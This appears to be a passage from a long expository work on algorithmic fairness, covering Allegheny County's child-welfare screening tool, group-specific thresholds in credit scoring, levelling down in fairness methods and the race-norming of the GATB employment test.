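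The developers chose LASSO because it was easier to install and check than the tree-based models, and because the high-risk label raised the chance of removal by similar proportions for Black and non-Black children. These reasons are sound, but neither concerns accuracy. The developers had also set LASSO to keep the simplest model whose AUC was within one standard error of the best, so they had already accepted that another benefit could justify a slightly lower AUC.

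The county faces the same kind of decision about probation records. Keeping them improves overall accuracy by a tiny amount at most and raises families' scores for a relative's past contact with the courts, but dropping them may mean missing a few children whom the records would have helped to identify. The test results don't settle which option is better, so whoever picks the inputs is making policy, including a developer who keeps every input that raises the AUC and perhaps doesn't notice the choice.

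### The county's defence

Before launching the tool, the county commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. They concluded in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) that the tool was ethically appropriate if the county followed their recommendations. These included staff training, continued monitoring and effective help for families.

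Dare and Gambrill argued that the tool should be compared with what staff would do without it. Staff already decided which families to investigate, and they made mistakes and had biases too. According to an older version of the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff had been closing 27% of the highest-risk cases without an investigation and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Dare and Gambrill saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

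They also thought biased records mattered less here than in predictive policing, because a high score leads to a visit in which a professional can find out whether the child is at risk and offer help. The auditors, by contrast, argue that child welfare agencies often respond to poverty with punishment, and an investigation can end with a court removing a child.

In *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county agreed with the review. It called the tool more accurate and transparent than existing practice, and noted that the model used only data that screeners could already look up. It also promised that the score would never override a worker's clinical judgement. That promise fits poorly with the high-risk rule, under which a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor to intervene.

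To check whether the score reflected harm as well as official decisions, the developers linked the records to those of the local children's hospital. Children with the high-risk label had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for an injury, which supports the county's claim that the model detects real danger. The figure was 1.89 for non-Black children but only 1.41 for Black children, so the label predicted injury less well for the group that received it more often.

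The review makes a good case for using a model if it improves on unaided judgement. That case does not help the county choose between a model with probation records and one without, because neither is clearly more accurate than the other.

### What call screeners did with the scores

Call screeners often disagreed with the tool. Allegheny County DHS reports that, in the tool's early period, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations that a score of 18 or more made mandatory. During the tool's first year, a software fault made it display some wrong scores. According to the county's summary of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the wrong ones on their screens.

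*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. It used reports from 2016 to 2018, when the tool's first version was in use.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
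| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, all scores classed as high | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, only scores in the mandatory range | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial gap from 17.9 to 7.1 points. Some screeners said they disregarded a high score when they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty. They had to guess, because the tool does not show them how it reached a score.

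The size of this effect depends on the comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool was not designed to be used alone. The 17.9-point gap also comes from investigating every child in a "high" category that covers 58% of children, far more than the county's mandatory range does. Investigating only the children in the mandatory range would produce a gap of 11.7 points, still wider than the workers' gap, which hardly changed when the county introduced the tool.

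Some of the results also depended on how the researchers prepared the data. In April 2022 the county sent them corrected records and new rules for excluding reports. When they redid the analysis, the finding about racial gaps held, but the calculated share of Black children investigated after the tool's launch fell from 61.8% to 50.2%. The tool alone had originally been more accurate than the workers, at 51.0% against 46.5%, but was slightly less accurate in the new analysis, at 48.4% against 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

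Workers may also ignore a score for reasons unrelated to fairness. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and took note of very high or low ones, but were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with it, they said that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and did not take the context into account.

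### Did the tool widen racial gaps?

The audit's figures of 33% and 20% describe what the tool would recommend, not whether the county treats Black families worse than it did before 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied that question using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch but later partly widened again. Among reports with scores of 18 or more, it shrank by 6.0 points, and this reduction lasted.

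The household rule can label more Black families high risk even as screeners treat families with that label more equally. Before the tool, screeners investigated high-scoring Black families more often than white families with similar scores. When investigation became the default for all high-scoring families, the investigation rate rose more for white families.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the racial gap in removals within three months fell by about half, though the evidence for this was weaker. Investigations that found no substantiated neglect became less common for both groups. The rate of cases in which the county closed a report and a child entered foster care within six months also fell, by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families.

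Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, so they have an interest in its success. The ACLU campaigns against such tools, and the audit ends with a call to dismantle unequal systems. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but independent researchers should repeat both analyses on current data.

The audit used reports that were at least about nine years old when it was published, and the county had already replaced the version of the tool it tested. Because the data predate the tool's launch, the ACLU of Florida says only that the household rule "could have" created unfair outcomes in its plain-language account. The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication.

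### Changes since the audit

In September 2023 the county published a summary of a second evaluation by Stanford University researchers, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. After the county introduced the tool and related policies, staff investigated fewer low-risk reports and more high-risk ones. The racial gap in investigations fell by 32%, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the pandemic and other policy changes made the comparison harder.

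The county's 2024 paper still described the household rule. It also listed plans to improve training, give screeners feedback on their overrides and perhaps replace the single score with several for different outcomes, such as removal or injury. It did not propose showing a separate score for each child. More detail might not change much. The Colorado tool lists every child's score and the probability of removal, with the highest score most prominent, but workers there appear to have discussed only the 1-to-20 scores.

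The county still uses the tool, according to its current web page, which describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The older page described it as the chance that the child would need to leave home, as Rittenhouse and colleagues still did in 2026. Unless the county has since trained the model on a different label, the new wording presents a forecast of what a court will do as a forecast of harm, much as vendors presented forecasts of cost as forecasts of health needs.

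## Setting a different threshold for each group

Allegheny County uses the same threshold of 18 for families of all races. An organisation can instead leave the scores unchanged and give each group its own threshold. It doesn't need to retrain the model, so it can do this even with a vendor's model that it cannot inspect. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to choose the thresholds and tried the method on US credit scores.

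### Error rates that every group can share

The method needs past records that give each person's score, group and outcome. In this study a positive case is someone who repays. The true positive rate is therefore the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves. To achieve equalised odds, the lender takes four steps:

1. For each group, it tries every possible threshold and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The points form a curve that runs from 0% on both rates (refuse everyone) to 100% on both (approve everyone). The AUC is the area under this curve.
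2. It finds the points that every group can reach. A group can reach any point on its own curve and, if the lender makes some decisions at random, points below it. The best shared points therefore lie along whichever curve is lowest.
3. It picks the shared point at which errors cost least.
4. It sets each group's threshold to produce that point, using random draws where no fixed threshold will do.

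Suppose the lender has these options for two groups.

| Group and threshold | Defaulters approved | Repayers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strict | 10% | 60% |
| Group A, middle | 20% | 85% |
| Group A, lenient | 50% | 100% |
| Group B | 20% | 70% |

The score separates repayers from defaulters less well in Group B, and no fixed threshold gives Group A the same pair of rates as Group B. But the lender can use Group A's strict threshold 75% of the time and its lenient one 25% of the time. It then approves 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20% of the group's defaulters and 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 100% = 70% of its repayers. Members of Group A who score between the two thresholds have a one-in-four chance of a loan.

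Equalised odds now holds, but Group A's repayers are worse off. With the middle threshold, the lender could have approved 85% of them without approving any more defaulters. Compared with that threshold, the new arrangement denies loans to another 15 in every 100 of Group A's repayers without helping anyone in Group B get one.

Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. The lender can meet it with one fixed threshold per group, without random draws.

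Random draws are hard to defend to an applicant. Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, call them capricious if each person gets one draw and exploitable if people can apply again until they succeed. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that the threshold tool in Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, gave different results on identical runs until Narla fixed the seed for its random draws.

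Lenders often allow a small gap between groups instead of requiring exact equality. Banning random draws can also mean that an applicant's outcome changes more than once as the permitted gap shrinks. Nachum and Jiang proved that the same applicant can be refused when the lender allows a large gap, approved when it allows a small one and refused again under exact equality. They could rule this out only for a lender that had the best possible score and was free to use random draws.

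A lender could also pass the cases in the middle to a person. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, used two thresholds per group and left everyone between them undecided. This let them make approvals and refusals equally reliable for both groups among the people who got a decision. By choosing more carefully whom to leave undecided, they also equalised the true and false positive rates, and they tested this on the COMPAS data. The conflict between fairness measures returns, however, once one counts the decisions later made on the remaining cases.

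### Five ways to lend on the same scores

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 for their test, which the Federal Reserve had gathered for its report to Congress. They call these FICO scores, although they were TransRisk scores from the credit bureau TransUnion. Borrowers counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people.

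They imagined a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of repaying. This lender loses about 4.6 times as much on a loan that defaults as it earns on one that is repaid (82 ÷ 18). They then compared five rules.

| Rule | What is the same for every group | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds set for profit | The repayment rate at the threshold (82%) | 100% |
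| One threshold | The score at the threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of repayers approved | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The shares of repayers and of defaulters approved | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | The share of all applicants approved | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who would have repaid found it much harder to get a loan than others who would have repaid. Under statistical parity, they found it easier. Equal opportunity removed the gap and cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, compared with 30.2% for statistical parity.

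Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. The score predicted repayment best for white people, but under equalised odds the lender could not use that extra accuracy. It had to treat every group as if the score were only as accurate as it was for the group whose repayment was hardest to predict. The lender also lent more cautiously, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

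The profit figures depend on an artificial set-up. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account because this made the differences between the rules easier to see. At the score where 18% of people default on some account, only about 2% default on a particular new loan. The figures also leave out the effects on borrowers. Equal opportunity makes it easier for minority applicants who will default to get loans, which can harm them.

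The first rule, unlike the second, holds everyone to the same standard of risk, even though the first may look like discrimination and the second like equal treatment. Its thresholds differ only because people with the same score repaid at somewhat different rates in different groups. The first rule and the last three would be illegal for a US lender because they take account of race, much as group cut-offs are illegal in employment tests.

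### The case for one standard of risk

The rival to equal error rates starts from costs. Suppose a right approval gains *b*, a wrong one costs *c*, and an applicant will repay with probability *p*. The expected result of approving the applicant is:

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is above zero when:

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

With a gain of 18 and a cost of 82, the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying, *p*, is above 82%. Group membership does not appear in the formula, although it may help estimate *p*.

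Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that a single threshold of this kind produces the greatest total benefit. They also proved that using a different threshold for each group equalises selection rates or false positive rates with the smallest loss of benefit. Any departure from the single threshold still reduces the total. If the lender approves a Group B applicant with a 75% chance of repaying, it expects to lose 7. If it refuses a Group A applicant with an 88% chance, it gives up an expected gain of 6. Reversing both decisions would improve its expected result by 13.

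In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that this rule is also fairer, because it treats people with similar risks alike. They accept that estimating risk accurately may require considering group membership. In the Florida data, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A court that used one score threshold for both sexes would detain some women while releasing men who were more dangerous.

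They use the same data to show how equal error rates can harm both groups. A false positive here is a defendant whom the court detains but who would not have committed a violent crime. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one such crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. To equalise false positive rates at the least cost, the court would need thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The 2018 text attaches these numbers to the wrong groups. A lower threshold for Black defendants would widen the gap, and the discussion that follows treats the white threshold as the stricter one.)

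The court would then detain white defendants with a 20% risk, even though by its own standard detaining them does more harm than good. It would also release Black defendants with a 30% risk. Since people mostly commit violent crimes against someone they know, many of their victims would be Black.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's deeper objection is that error rates depend on people who are far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose 100 Black defendants would not reoffend and a court detains 30 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. The police then start arresting Black people for minor drug offences, which brings in 50 more defendants, all low-risk, and the court releases them. The false positive rate falls to 30 out of 150, or 20%, even though the court treats nobody better and the police treat 50 people worse.

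Making predictions worse can also lower the false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel averaged the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and kept the threshold at 25%. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

### What the formula needs

The single threshold is only as good as the estimate of *p*. At the hospital in Obermeyer's study, a single cut-off still disadvantaged Black patients because the scores predicted cost instead of need. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and recommend choosing a better label. Equalising error rates might not have helped either, because errors counted against the same cost label would be errors in predicting cost instead of need. Hardt and colleagues warn that their own method also needs a reliable record of the outcome.

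Scores can also mislead when they leave out information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that rates applicants only by postcode. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank could then use a single threshold to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice in which US banks refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods.

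People must also agree on *b* and *c*. A bank counts only its own gains and losses, but a regulator might add the value of a loan to the borrower. If that raises *b*, the gain from a right approval, from 18 to 28, the threshold falls from 82% to 82 ÷ 110, or about 75%. If only one group gets this extra benefit, because its members have nowhere else to borrow, the formula gives that group a lower threshold. The argument for a single threshold then supports using two. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for such cases. They mention a suggestion that detaining a Black defendant may do more social harm than detaining a white one, and note that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

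Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates partly by pointing to their effect on lenders. A lender that seeks only profit has little reason to learn how to assess a small group, so it refuses loans to creditworthy people in that group. If the lender must approve the same share of repayers in every group, poor predictions cost it money, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a gap in false positive rates does not prove that the predictions are worse for one group. In their Florida model, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for white ones, but the AUC was slightly higher too (0.76 against 0.75). The credit scores support Hardt and colleagues better, because the whole ROC curves differed and the score predicted less well for minority groups. An organisation should therefore compare the curves before it assumes that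 better data would close a gap.

People cannot determine which rule is right in a given case from statistics on scores, groups and outcomes alone. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two invented situations. In one, the most accurate score uses a fact that merely indicates a person's group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which directly affects repayment but differs between groups. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, yet both produce the same statistics.

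### Equality by missing more cancers

In the example with Groups A and B, the lender achieved equality by refusing loans to people in the better-off group who would have repaid them. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down and that doing so is rarely justified. They give the example of cancer screening, where a lower true positive rate means more patients go untreated.

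Suppose a screening program finds 90% of cancers in Group A and 70% in Group B. Each group has 1,000 people with cancer and 10,000 without. Finding more cancers requires lowering the threshold, which also causes more false alarms. The false alarm rates in the table are invented but plausible.

| Share of cancers found (A, B) | Missed in A | Missed in B | Missed in total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
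| 90%, 70% (original) | 100 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 70%, 70% | 300 | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| 80%, 80% | 200 | 200 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 90%, 80% | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 90%, 90% | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2,500 |

Equalising at 70% means missing 200 more cancers, all in Group A, and finding no more cancers in Group B. The only benefit is 400 fewer false alarms, also in Group A. A report that gave only the gap between the groups would show it falling from 20 points to zero.

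Equalising at 80% is closer to what fairness software usually does, which is to help one group while harming the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that the software searches for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness condition. Closing a gap loses the least accuracy when the software changes the decisions the model is least confident about, and both groups contain people with such decisions. They found this pattern in example code for Fairlearn and for IBM's AI Fairness 360. The fourth row of the table shows, though, that the program could help Group B just as much without changing outcomes for Group A.

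Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do nothing to help the worse-off group. If a hospital programme has a fixed number of places, giving a place to one patient means another cannot have it, so a loss for one group can help the worse-off group.

### The egalitarian answer

A strict egalitarian thinks equality is good in itself, and so considers the second row of the table better than the first in at least one respect. Most egalitarians also care about how well people's lives go, and can say that equality has some value but not enough to justify 200 missed cancers. This defends the ideal of equality, but not software designed to achieve equality without giving any weight to the missed cancers.

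Levelling down can also serve another goal, as when officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for the favoured group to pressure a company to improve it for everyone. They also accept levelling down where it removes an unfair advantage in a competition for scarce goods, such as funding for college sport.

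Other cases show why equal treatment may not be enough. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. Black and white residents then had the same access to public pools, but the city had made clear that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. The program in the table could require at least 80% in each group, which gives the fourth row. Making results worse for a group already above the minimum does not help satisfy the rule. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. An organisation that accepts or rejects people may raise the better-off group's threshold if it puts more weight on equality, whereas putting more weight on the worst-off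 group lowers no group's acceptance rate.

Setting a minimum can also increase false alarms. In the table, raising the share of cancers found in Group B from 70% to 80% finds 100 more cancers and causes 500 more false alarms, or five for each additional cancer. Going from 80% to 90% causes ten for each. A health service willing to accept seven would stop at 80%, and would leave Group A at 90% if finding more cancers there meant more than seven false alarms each. This is the same as applying a single standard of risk, because one cancer for every seven false alarms is a threshold of one in eight for everybody. A minimum of 80% is consistent with that standard, but a health service that set the minimum at 90% would be valuing a cancer in Group B more highly than one in Group A.

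Mittelstadt and colleagues tested minimum rates on the Adult census data. They raised the share of women predicted to have high incomes until it matched the share for men, and left the predictions for men unchanged. This was typically less accurate than the standard method for the same degree of equality. Most of their plots show results on the training data, so the effect on new people could differ.

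### Moving thresholds against other methods

Hardt's method led to hundreds of papers that claimed to improve on it, usually by changing the training data or the training process. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested these claims by training 11,000 models for 11 tasks, using six sets of US census and health survey data. They left out the COMPAS and German credit data because both contain known errors.

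"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers required exact equality between groups from the threshold method but allowed other methods a small gap, which sacrifices much less accuracy. They also compared methods that started from different models, so a new method could perform better simply because its underlying model was more accurate.

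Cruz and Hardt corrected the first flaw by writing software that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. They corrected the second by taking models that others had trained to be fair and resetting the group thresholds to maximise accuracy alone. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the underlying scores are. They then picked the model whose unprocessed version was most accurate and adjusted its thresholds to allow smaller and smaller gaps.

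This model matched or beat all the others at every level of equality, within the margin of error. In three of the five census tasks, the best starting model had been trained with a fairness method, which helped by producing better scores. Hardt and colleagues' earlier theory predicts this result, because it implies that thresholds set on a nearly perfect score are nearly the best possible.

The result covers only tabular data, not images or text, and only methods with usable software. It also assumes that the organisation knows each person's group and is allowed to use that information. Allowing a small gap can also remove the need for random draws, as a gap of 5 points did in one of Cruz and Hardt's examples.

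*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends the theory to many measures of fairness. It proves that the best trade-offs between fairness and an organisation's own goals always use a threshold for each group on the chance of success, whichever technique the developer uses. In one example, a method that changed the training process ended up applying different thresholds to different groups without access to group membership. A law that forbids the use of race in a decision may therefore not prevent a model from effectively applying different thresholds by race.

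Some of these thresholds are upper limits. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) considers a rule that a set share of the people selected from a group must succeed. If that share is lower than the group's base rate, an organisation can select the most people by taking those below a certain score and rejecting the best candidates, which satisfies the rule but is hard to defend as fair.

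### Who gained and lost in recent tests

Although threshold adjustment is the best available method, it can substantially reduce accuracy. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, applied equalised-odds thresholds to four census tasks. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off subgroup by race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off subgroup.

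In Tomar's tests, only 1.7% of the adjustments that narrowed a gap kept accuracy within 1 point of the original model. Tomar concludes that the method works by levelling down, which means reducing gaps by making the better-off group worse off. The accuracy results support this, but accuracy counts wrongful approvals and wrongful denials equally, so a group could still have gained approvals that its members valued. The results do not contradict Cruz and Hardt, who allowed partial corrections and compared each one with other ways of reaching the same degree of equality.

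Tomar also examined smaller subgroups when the thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex. In 94.2% of these cases, either the gap between race-and-sex subgroups grew or accuracy fell for the worst-off subgroup. But the same was true in 55.0% of comparisons between two runs of the uncorrected model that differed only in their random seeds. Among adjustments that kept accuracy within 1 point, the rate was 61.7%, too close to 55.0% to rule out chance.

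Narla tested Fairlearn's threshold tool on eight tasks, including lending, education and health care, and found that its effect depended on the size of the original gap between groups. Where selection rates differed by more than 20 percentage points, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. Where they differed by less than 5 points, it widened the gap in 3 of 4, although four cases are too few to establish how often the tool harms a model that is already nearly fair. All five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on records that the model had not seen in training. An organisation can take both steps before it changes anyone's result.

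Software can also help the wrong group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections for systems that warn colleges about struggling students. For one characteristic, two of six implementations favoured the group that was already better off, because they automatically treated the smaller group as disadvantaged.

Levelling down has occurred in practice in Meta's ad system. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusts who sees ads for opportunities such as housing to make the audience more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested this with real ads. The adjustment improved results on the settlement's measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement did not require Meta to prevent a drop in total views, and the paper recommends that future rules address this risk.

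*Fairness under Competition* (2025) proves that when several organisations make similar decisions, making each one satisfy equal opportunity can make the overall result less equal. Suppose two lenders each approve all the repayers in Group A and 80% of those in Group B, but refuse different people in Group B. Every repayer can then get a loan from at least one lender. Each lender now equalises its rates by refusing 20% of Group A's repayers at random. Both lenders satisfy equal opportunity, but 4% of Group A's repayers (20% of 20%) can't get a loan from either, while every repayer in Group B still can get one.

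## Adjusting scores by race: an employment test and a kidney equation

A lender that lowers the threshold by 10 points for one group makes the same decisions as one that adds 10 points to that group's scores and keeps a single threshold. Two well-known US adjustments changed the scores. In the 1980s, employment offices raised Black and Hispanic job seekers' results on an aptitude test, which helped them reach employers. For about 20 years, laboratories also raised Black patients' results on a test of kidney function, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay a transplant.

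### One raw score, three percentiles

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) measured reasoning, perception and physical coordination. State employment offices used it to choose which job seekers to send to employers. The US Employment Service, the Department of Labor branch that supplied the test, had concluded by 1980 that scores helped predict performance in almost every job. But Black people scored about one standard deviation below white people on average, and Hispanic people about half a standard deviation below. According to *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994), the agency feared that most employers would avoid the test because using it would lead them to hire so few Black and Hispanic applicants that they could be sued.

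In 1981 the agency gave state offices a new scoring system, which it called within-group scoring and critics called race-norming. It had three steps:

1. The office combined an applicant's results into a raw score for each of five families of jobs.
2. It looked up each raw score in a table for the applicant's group (Black, Hispanic or "other", which mainly meant white and Asian). The table gave a percentile from 1 to 99, showing how the applicant ranked within that group.
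3. It referred applicants in order of percentile, whatever their group.

For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. In another job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70.

Those last two figures can be used to roughly reconstruct the conversion. The average gap in that job family was one standard deviation, so if both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, one standard deviation is 327 − 283 = 44 points. The 70th percentile of a bell curve is 0.52 standard deviations, or 23 points, above the average. The group averages were therefore about 260 and 304.

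| Applicant with a raw score of 283 | Group average | Distance from the average | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 260 | 0.52 standard deviations above | 70 |
| White | 304 | 0.48 standard deviations below | 32 |

Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group. Applicants did not know about the separate tables either. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) describes a man named Holman who took the test in Virginia in 1989. His handout falsely stated that a score of 50 meant he had done better than 49% of test-takers nationwide.

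### Whom an imperfect test turns away

The Justice Department challenged the system in 1986 as discrimination against white applicants. The two departments agreed to stop expanding it until a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, had studied it. In the committee's 1989 report, the chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* gives the test's average correlation with job performance as 0.30, with values between 0.20 and 0.40 in about 90% of the jobs studied. With a correlation of 0.30, someone at the 16th percentile on the test still has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker.

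The committee had corrected the 0.30 for unreliable performance ratings. Another chapter, the National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, compares uncorrected correlations from 72 studies of 6,290 Black and 11,923 non-minority workers. The average correlation was 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for the others. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less, though many of these samples were small.

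Despite the weaker correlation, a single prediction formula would have slightly overrated Black workers, because on average they received slightly lower performance ratings than white workers with the same test score. But those ratings usually came from supervisors, and if supervisors rated Black workers too harshly, that bias could explain the apparent overrating.

The committee's argument for adjusting scores applied even if the test was unbiased. An imperfect test screens out some people who would have done the job well, and a group with lower average scores loses more of its capable members this way. The committee illustrated this by applying an arbitrary pass mark to the scores of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who were already employed.

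| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who fail the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who pass the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| People who pass but are poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The test favours white carpenters by the standards in the first two rows, but Black carpenters by the standard in the third, because Black carpenters who pass are more likely to do poorly at work than white carpenters who pass. The dispute over COMPAS had the same structure 27 years later. The committee knew that the standards conflicted and chose the one in the first row, reasoning that a test's flaws should not do the most harm to people already burdened by discrimination.

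### How large an adjustment?

The committee worked out how many points this standard would require. Suppose average test scores differ by *m* standard deviations and the test has a correlation of *r* with performance. If a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, their average performance differs by only *r* × *m*. That difference in performance accounts for *r* × (*r* × *m*) of the gap in test scores. The rest is the gap between equally good workers, and closing it requires:

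adjustment = (1 − *r*²) × *m*

With a correlation of 0.30 and a gap of one standard deviation, the formula adds 0.91 standard deviations, almost as much as the full standard deviation added by within-group scoring. Critics argued that the committee had underestimated how well the test predicted performance, but even with a correlation of 0.50, the formula would add 0.75 standard deviations.

The committee then compared ways of referring applicants, assuming a gap of 0.9 standard deviations and equal predictive power in both groups.

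| Order of referral | Majority applicants referred | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 20% | 4% | 0.22 |
| Within-group percentile | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Score adjusted by the formula | 20% | 19% | 0.20 |

The loss of predictive power seems small compared with the change in referrals. The loss was larger when the committee assumed that a single formula overrates Black workers, with predictive power falling from 0.23 to 0.18. An employer with three candidates for each job would barely notice such a drop, but one with 10 or 20 could lose noticeably more.

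The committee recommended that the offices keep adjusting scores but be open about it. Employers would see each applicant's percentile within a named comparison group and the applicant's chance of being an above-average worker. The committee also suggested referring everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted scores. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would receive three white and three Black ones. No white applicant would lose a referral, though each would face more competition for the job.

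It also found a plain error in the existing tables. The agency had calculated the gap by pooling workers from all the jobs in a family, which exaggerates the gap if minority workers are concentrated in lower-scoring jobs. In the committee's example, the gap is 6 points within each of two jobs but 7 points when the jobs are pooled. The agency could correct this error whether or not it thought adjusting scores was fair.

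### Merit, equal treatment and the 1991 ban

The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* traces the opposition to the principles of equality under the law, individualism and merit. On this view, an employer should judge a person on ability alone, and a racial classification is wrong even when its purpose is benign. Opponents also objected that a white applicant who lost a place to someone with a lower raw score would bear the burden of discrimination that he or she may have had no part in. Supporters replied that discrimination had harmed Black people as a group, so the remedy could also apply to the group, and that a policy meant to include people differs from one meant to exclude them.

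Gottfredson added the more technical objection that the test's errors hurt low scorers of every race, while the adjustment raised the scores of all Black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. It helped high-scoring Black applicants first, because offices referred people from the top down, and it did nothing for a capable white applicant with a low score. This is a strong objection to the claim that the adjustment corrects errors for individuals, but a weaker one to the committee's narrower aim of giving good workers in each group the same chance.

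Gottfredson also estimated what an adjustment of about one standard deviation would do to the carpenters' results. The number of good Black workers who fail would drop from 8 to 2, but the number of poor Black workers who pass would rise from 5 to 17. The employer would therefore pass two additional poor workers for each additional good one, a drawback that the committee's overall correlations do not show. The test would classify 26 of the 45 Black carpenters correctly, down from 32. These figures come from a simulation on a small sample, so they are not a forecast for other jobs.

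The Civil Rights Act of 1991 (*Public Law 102-166*) forbids employers and employment agencies to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It therefore rules out both within-group percentiles and the group thresholds that researchers later proposed to achieve equalised odds.

Employers and psychologists then looked for other ways to reduce the gap. One was banding, which treats two scores as equal unless they differ by more than measurement error can plausibly explain. The Wonderlic, a common employment test, has a reliability of 0.88, so the usual 95% standard gives a band of 1.96 × √(2 × 0.12) ≈ 0.96 standard deviations. The average gap between Black and white applicants on the test was 0.97 standard deviations. An employer that favoured minority applicants within each band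 could therefore remove most of the gap in hiring without changing any scores. Gottfredson regarded this as race-norming under another name, because a higher score still predicts better work even when the difference is within the margin of error.

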